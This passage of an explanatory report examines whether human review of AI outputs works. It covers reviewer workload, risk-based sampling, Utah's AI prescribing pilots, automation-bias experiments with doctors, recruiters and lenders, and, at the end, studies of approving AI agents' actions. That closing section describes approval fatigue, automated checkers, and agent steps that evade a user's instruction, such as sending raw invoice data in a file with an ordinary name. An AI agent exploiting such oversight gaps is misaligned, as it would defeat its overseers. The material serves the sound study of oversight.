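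Reviewing 10,000 outputs at three minutes each takes 500 hours. If a bank officer can do 100 hours of careful checking a month, the bank needs five officers to review that many outputs monthly. With two officers, it can either leave 6,000 outputs unread or spend only 72 seconds on each of the 10,000.

Naito expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip or skim outputs, and they catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that gave examiners fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

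The organisation may not notice the decline, because it can count only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose the bank's volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 outputs a month, 5% of them wrong, while its review hours stay the same. Each output now gets half the time, and the detection rate falls from 60% to, say, 30%. The officers still catch 300 errors a month, so the monthly count of corrections doesn't change, but the number they miss rises from 200 to 700.

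Review becomes nominal in this way whenever output keeps growing faster than the time reviewers have. Naito proves that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the workload will eventually exceed capacity. If the bank uses 500 of its 600 available hours and volume grows 30% a year, it will run out of hours in about eight months. At that rate, doubling the number of reviewers adds only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth works better, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

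Naito did not calibrate the model to real institutions. It is meant for institutions that anyone can flood with submissions, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital's staff may keep up with AI-assisted diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. The bank is in between, because it decides what the assistant does but not how many people write in. AESIA's advice to validate every high-risk action even at high volume can work only if the deployer hires enough reviewers or restricts what the system produces.

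### Sampling and sorting by risk

A bank that can't properly review every output can read a random sample, or use automated checks to pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes the second approach for a system that rewrites medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities or low vision.

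Jerry and colleagues built a pipeline that automatically checks each text against the patient's structured medication data. If the text contradicts the dose or timing, leaves out a safety warning or is too hard to read, the system holds it until a person has reviewed it. Supervisors monitor how often the checks are triggered and how often reviewers override the system, and they adjust the thresholds. The system logs which signal triggered each review and the reviewer's reasons. Jerry and colleagues report no user study, so it isn't yet known how well the automated signals match people's judgement.

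Reviewing only the outputs that automated checks flag can leave fewer errors than reviewing every output. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that automated checks flag 2,000 outputs, including 400 of the wrong ones. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors she sees and introduces errors into 2% of the correct outputs she sees. If she reviews only the flagged outputs, 292 of the 10,000 will still be wrong, compared with 390 if she reviews them all.

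| Approach | Time | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 500 hours | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| Review a random 2,000 | 100 hours | 60 | 38 | 478 |
| Review the 2,000 flagged | 100 hours | 240 | 32 | 292 |

Reviewing only the flagged outputs leaves the fewest errors and takes a fifth of the time of full review. Only 1.25% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, which is below the break-even point, so reviewing them too would add more errors than it removed. This holds only if the checks are good at flagging errors. If the 2,000 flagged outputs contained only 200 of the errors, 416 wrong outputs would remain, more than under full review.

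Random sampling helps the bank estimate how often the system goes wrong and find errors that the automated checks cannot detect. It does little for the individual applicant, whose letter will probably go unread. The bank could review every flagged output and a random 200 of the rest, which would add ten hours.

Sterz and colleagues mention another way to sort cases, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people have made more accurate decisions when restricted to such a set.

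Having reviewers approve every case is still the better choice when one error could do severe or irreversible harm and the reviewers have the time. Checking only a sample is suitable when errors are minor or easy to correct, such as a wrong branch opening time.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has let companies move in stages from human approval of every AI output to human review of a sample. The state can temporarily relax rules for a particular AI service, and in October 2026 it added three pilots, for acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

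In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Oversight loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

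The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, makes this kind of plan enforceable. It runs for twelve months from launch and binds Nolla to the testing and oversight methods in its own proposal, which can change only if all parties sign. Nolla is "fully responsible" for monitoring and may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The state does not endorse the technology.

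The stages make sense for acne creams because, if a physician finds an unsuitable cream the next day, the patient can usually stop using it with little harm. The same plan would be reckless for the insulin pump, where a wrong dose could injure the patient before anyone reviewed it.

However, the numbers of patients are small. Even if physicians found no errors in 500 patients, the error rate could still be 0.6% by the 3/*n* rule, or about 1% if physicians catch only 60% of errors. Serious reactions that affect one patient in several thousand would probably not appear.

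The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets required rates of agreement between clinician and AI for a parallel pilot. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests before the system sends them, and the two must agree in more than 98% of cases. The clinician reviews the next 1,000 after they are sent, and the required rate is 99%. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. The company also reports to the state every month.

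Agreement between the clinician and the AI is a weak measure of accuracy if the clinician sees the AI's answer first. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the clinician notices only 30% of the errors but never overrides a correct answer. They will disagree in 1.5% of cases, and the AI will have about a two-in-three chance of passing the first stage. A careless reviewer therefore makes the system more likely to be given more autonomy. It would be safer to have some clinicians decide without seeing the AI's answer and then compare the two.

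Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows how contentious these stages can be. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. A physician was still reviewing every refill when state officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

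In that pilot, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10% of later ones, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Patients pay $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a three-minute check costs $6, which is more than the fee, so the company has a strong financial reason to move from full review to sampling. If physicians caught 60% of the errors in the renewals they reviewed, a 10% sample would catch only 6% of all errors, and patients would depend almost entirely on the AI's accuracy.

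A bank that copied this approach would also need rules for tightening review again. The assistant should return to the first stage after a new model version or a revised lending rule is introduced.

### How to tell real review from nominal review

No single measurement shows whether reviewers are doing their job. The bank can collect several, each with its own weakness:

| Sign | What it can reveal | Weakness |
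|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | An open window does not prove attention, and experts are quick on easy cases |
| Documents opened | Approvals without a look at the payslip | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never change anything | It mixes corrected errors with spoiled outputs, and a very good AI needs few overrides |
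| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers may try harder in a test, and planted errors may be easier to spot |
| Second review without the AI's answer | Errors that the first reviewer accepted | It costs extra time, and both reviewers can be wrong |
| Successful complaints | Errors that reached applicants | Many people never learn of the error or never complain |

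Managers can easily misread the override rate, because two officers with the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. The rate equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the officer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the officer makes wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. An officer who catches 60% of errors and makes 2% of correct outputs wrong will override 4.9% of cases, and 3.9% of outputs will be wrong after review. A colleague who catches only 10% of errors and makes 4.6% of correct outputs wrong will also override about 4.9% of cases, but about 8.9% of outputs will be wrong after review. To tell the two apart, someone has to check a sample of their overrides and approvals against the documents.

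Planting errors is a more direct way to measure whether staff catch mistakes. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see how staff respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to mark it as wrong and give the right one. The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would restrict it to test environments, since staff could act on a planted error in live work.

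That restriction protects patients and applicants, but staff in a test environment may guess that they are being tested. The bank can make the test more like real work by using realistic files and ordinary working hours, and by mixing the errors with plenty of correct outputs. It also needs enough errors to estimate detection rates precisely. An officer who catches 12 out of 20 errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. If the bank keeps errors as rare as they are in real work, at 5%, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 files, or 100 hours of review at three minutes per file.

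## Do professionals catch AI mistakes?

The bank can estimate how many errors its officers catch by planting some in their files. Researchers have run similar tests, mostly on doctors and occasionally on recruiters and lenders. In most of these experiments, wrong AI advice made professionals less accurate, though how much varied widely with the task and the reviewer's expertise. Courts have sanctioned some lawyers for filing text containing AI errors they had not checked for, but sanctions don't show what share of errors lawyers catch.

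### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. Other physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing who had received the flawed recommendations.

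In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's cases came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the flawed group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the altered ones. That figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors, because a physician who never opened the recommendation could still be right. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

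The trial compared good AI advice with flawed AI advice and had no group of doctors working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than they would have been on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial also cannot show that AI training is useless, because every participant had taken the course.

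The planted errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. If the whole 14-point loss came from the three altered cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. At that rate, an AI that was wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points. But the loss per error could be larger in real work, because people check less carefully when errors are rare.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes a comparison with unaided doctors. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had hard-to-diagnose conditions. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and showed the physician possible diagnoses. In the others, it still produced suggestions, but the physician could not see them. The researchers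 could therefore count how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

When the assistant was wrong, physicians agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. This 17-point difference suggests automation bias, but it was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Across all consultations, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it. The assistant probably misled them in some cases and helped them in more. However, the unaided physicians could not look anything up, so the comparison favoured the assistant more than ordinary practice would. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

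### Radiologists and mammograms

The best-known numbers on automation bias come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, before most hospitals had any experience of generative AI. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

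| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, 30% of them were wrong in the main part of the test, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

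AI can also mislead a reader by failing to flag something. In a 2026 eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Unlike Dratsch and colleagues' figures, these compare aided with unaided work. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The bank's equivalent would be a summary that leaves out an applicant's second job, which gives the officer nothing to disagree with.

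Yet AI improved breast screening in a much larger Swedish trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

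The two results are compatible. Suppose an AI overlooks 5 of every 100 cancers. At the eye-tracking study's rates, readers would find between three and four of those five without AI and about two with it. Screening would still improve overall if the AI's prompts helped readers find just two more of the other 95. Overall detection can therefore improve even when reviewers become worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is good for most patients but bad for those whose cancer the AI missed.

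*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger benefit from experience than Dratsch and colleagues did. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Among early-stage residents, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% when the estimate was right to 45.3% when it was wrong. Among advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

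The task may explain the difference. The residents read written findings instead of judging images, and each wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points. An advanced resident could immediately see that a low risk estimate conflicted with a description of a plainly malignant lump, but errors are harder to detect when the evidence is ambiguous.

Wrong advice can mislead professionals whether they think it comes from an AI or a person. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. If the bank adds a second officer who sees the first officer's conclusion, the second may simply follow the first.

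### Recruiters and lenders

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. They first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play job and loan applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to pay back.

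The researchers then built two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one version. They earned more if the applicants they picked performed well. Those who used the generic AI had been told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

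The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the bias based on nationality.

The professionals still often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals did not single out the discriminatory advice when they overrode the AI, so a manager who saw only their high override rate might have mistaken them for vigilant reviewers.

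Choosing people to do sums for a few euros differs from real hiring, and nobody's career was at stake. But the participants made this kind of decision for a living, and in follow-up interviews some said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, concluded that individual oversight was not enough and recommended continuous monitoring of outcomes.

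An experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without suggestions and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The researchers simulated the AI suggestions so that they could control the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

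Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better in their ordinary work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs, and the recruiter could look at the list or skip it and search the database herself. The system hid names, photographs and gender. The study compared how often women and men in the database ended up on each list of candidates. A score of 1 meant parity, and a lower score meant too few women.

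| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched | 0.854 |

Recruiters who used the AI's list improved on it by choosing candidates from it, who scored 0.791, and by then running their own searches, which found candidates who scored 0.876. The Danish recruiters could look beyond the AI's list, which may explain much of the difference from the Commission's experiment, where participants could only choose between two applicants.

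The Danish data have limits too. Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest. The ratio measures gender balance, not whether the candidates suited the job. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

Better AI may make recruiters less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua, who described recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters.

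### A chatbot that left physicians' notes unchanged

The strongest evidence against widespread automation bias in real clinics comes from a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The other patients went straight to the specialist.

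Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot by themselves. If specialists had been copying its reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the others. Tao and colleagues found that a statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart. They also found no significant difference in medical history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They regard these results as compelling evidence that the specialists did not adopt the chatbot's content directly.

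The study is good evidence against wholesale copying but weak evidence on whether specialists catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. The reports openly contradicted the specialists' notes in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the area, though many notes were blank and so could not be compared. A specialist who adopted one wrong diagnosis in every fifty patients would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

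The specialists also spent an average of only 15 seconds on each report. Some may have avoided the chatbot's influence mainly because they didn't read its reports closely. But 72 of the 111 found the chatbot useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so the reports probably had some influence.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

A person who reviews an AI's work can produce a better result than they would alone, but a worse one than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

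*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a pattern that the average concealed. Combining people with AI tended to reduce performance when people made decisions and improve it when they created content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even calculation for review, in which an officer who improves a weak system's results can make a strong one's results worse.

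In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

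Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues used older systems that classify things, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests that people working with AI still do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better one by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 analysis had suggested that this shortfall might be fading, because it found no overall gain or loss among the 2022–23 studies alone.

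These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. More than 90% of the variation between results in the update reflects real differences between studies, and some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with help from a standard ordering algorithm. Those who also had a language model's advice did about 10% better than participants without the model or the model without participants, whichever did better.

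Mixed groups of doctors and AI systems have also made better diagnoses than groups of only one or the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. People and AI systems make different kinds of errors, so combining their answers cancels out some of the errors. This advantage depends on the person having her own opinion, because an officer who reads the assistant's answer first and adopts it adds no new information.

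### Which remedies work?

Researchers have barely tested whether teaching people about AI's weaknesses helps them catch its mistakes. The 44 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, though they might have done worse without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 participants, all of them trained, so it can't show whether training helped either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits before diagnosing cases with a chatbot, but they did not reliably tell when it was helping them and when it was misleading them.

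The evidence for training in the subject itself is stronger. In the breast-imaging study, advanced residents resisted wrong estimates that misled junior residents. The advanced residents also had more years of experience, so the rotation alone may not explain the difference. This suggests that a bank officer who knows employment contracts well will catch more errors than one who has only taken a course on language models.

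Warnings about specific answers have produced the clearest gain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

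Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The researchers tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured ratings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The colours can help only if the rating models detect the error, and a green rating on a wrong answer could make a physician less likely to question it.

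Warnings may also work less well when errors are rare. Suppose a warning appears for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half the answers are wrong, about 89% of warnings are justified. At the bank, where 5% of answers are wrong, only about 30% would be justified, and officers might learn to ignore the warnings.

An officer who is shown why the assistant reached a conclusion may still miss a bad reason. Many AI explanations are approximations that a separate method computes afterwards. Sánchez warns that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping anyone distinguish right from wrong. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could see how much weight the AI gave to gender and nationality, but they still followed the discriminatory version as often as the fair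 one.

Explanations seem to work better when people also learn whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. The combination of person and AI tended to do better than the better of the two working alone when participants received both explanations and feedback on outcomes, and worse when they received explanations without feedback. Other differences between the studies could explain this result, so the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

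Feedback is hard to arrange in lending because when an officer wrongly refuses an applicant, the bank never finds out that she would have repaid. Planted errors would give officers some of this feedback if someone told them afterwards which ones they missed.

Asking reviewers to form a judgement before they see the AI's answer has some experimental support. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that making people think first reduced over-reliance on AI. Sánchez recommends the practice for doctors but notes that its effect on their diagnostic performance is untested. The Danish recruiters, however, produced their most balanced lists after seeing the AI's recommendations. Seeing the AI's answer first may do less harm when people then do a fresh search than when they just click "approve".

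People may not check an AI tool's work even when they have to approve it. Islam and colleagues built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that stops at three points until the researcher approves its work, much as some AI agents ask permission before acting. After 63 people had used it for about 15 minutes, 35% reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to trust it more. The survey measured people's opinions of the output, not whether they checked it, so it shows a risk but not how often people fail to check.

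The bank could reasonably start with case-specific warnings, feedback on planted errors, and having officers write down the income figure from the payslip before they see the assistant's. None of these measures has a long record in real workplaces. The bank would need to measure how often officers catch errors and how often they override correct output, before and after each change, because a warning that makes officers suspicious of everything could also lead them to introduce errors into correct letters.

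### Do reviewers lose their skills?

Even a well-designed review depends on the reviewer being able to do the work without AI. The main evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after.

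The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez regards this as an early signal, not proof of lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things may have changed between the two periods, including the season and the mix of patients. For example, if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not changed. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline lasts. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured skill loss.

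Patients may still be better off with AI. In an earlier randomised trial of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues (2020) found that AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If both findings hold, a clinic benefits while the AI works but does worse when it is unavailable or wrong.

The same could happen at the bank. An officer who has read only the assistant's summaries for two years may be slow to find the start date in a complicated employment contract when the assistant is switched off. Sánchez suggests regular audits of unassisted work but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to do them. The bank could have each officer process a few files a month without the assistant, which would also provide a baseline for measuring whether the assistant helps.

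### Which conditions predict good detection?

Of the factors that may help professionals catch AI mistakes, subject expertise has the most consistent support. In both mammography experiments, more experienced readers were less likely to follow wrong advice, but Dratsch and colleagues found that expertise is not enough when the evidence is ambiguous.

How easily the reviewer can check the answer probably matters as much. Sánchez notes that AI has helped most where it points to a spot on an image, which a doctor can inspect in seconds. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose, however, can take as much reasoning as making it. No experiment has isolated this factor, but it would explain why AI-supported mammography succeeded while GPT-4 did little to help the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial.

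If the same conditions hold in lending, the bank should expect its officers to catch some of the assistant's errors far more often than others:

| Error | Why an officer might catch or miss it | Likely detection |
|---|---|---|
| £2,300 in the summary, £3,200 on the payslip | She can compare two numbers in seconds | Good, if she opens the payslip |
| A plausible but wrong reading of an employment contract | She has to interpret the contract herself | Depends on her knowledge and time |
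| A second job missing from the summary | Nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it | Poor, unless she reads the documents first |
| Slightly harsher treatment of women across thousands of files | Each file looks reasonable by itself | Almost none |

Competent reviewers can miss the last kind of error for years. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors and nurses had been responding to the alerts one patient at a time, and they could not have learned from any single alert how often the model was wrong.

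## Does approving an AI agent's actions work?

The doctors, recruiters and lenders in these experiments judged finished advice. An AI agent takes actions as it works, such as editing files, running programs and submitting forms. Many agents pause before a risky step and ask the user to allow or refuse it. But when Anthropic tested this on 1,053 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

### Why approving actions is harder than checking advice

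Suppose an engineer at the bank asks a coding agent, which writes and runs software, to fix a fault in the loan-enquiry assistant. In one afternoon the agent might ask her to approve 60 steps, such as running a test, installing a package or deleting old logs. She can approve a step in a second, but may need a minute to understand it.

She also wants the fault fixed, and every refusal delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that clicking through constant requests "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

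Approval requests can be hard to judge because they usually show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", a character that normally stands for the user's home directory. The agent had not marked it as part of a file name, so the command deleted the home directory.

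A step can also look harmless if the user has forgotten what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an external auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their instruction.

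### Anthropic's approval study

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, an automated checker reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment that compared the checker with people.

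A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the checker's decisions on the same commands.

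| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, and the checker's was 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many routine requests. But Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, part of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain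 why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence about whether approval works, because most of the commands are probably safe. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more informative. Users do object when they can understand a proposal and have an opinion about it, although they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

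Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks.

### How far can the 13.6% figure be trusted?

The testers may have been less careful than people are at work. They had no projects of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that a test environment was disposable. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A real mistake might be subtler, such as deleting the right kind of file in the wrong folder.

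The study estimates the group's average fairly precisely, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Because each tester saw only one planted command, it does not show whether some testers would catch most dangerous commands and others almost none. It also does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so it cannot be used to calculate the overall error rate after review.

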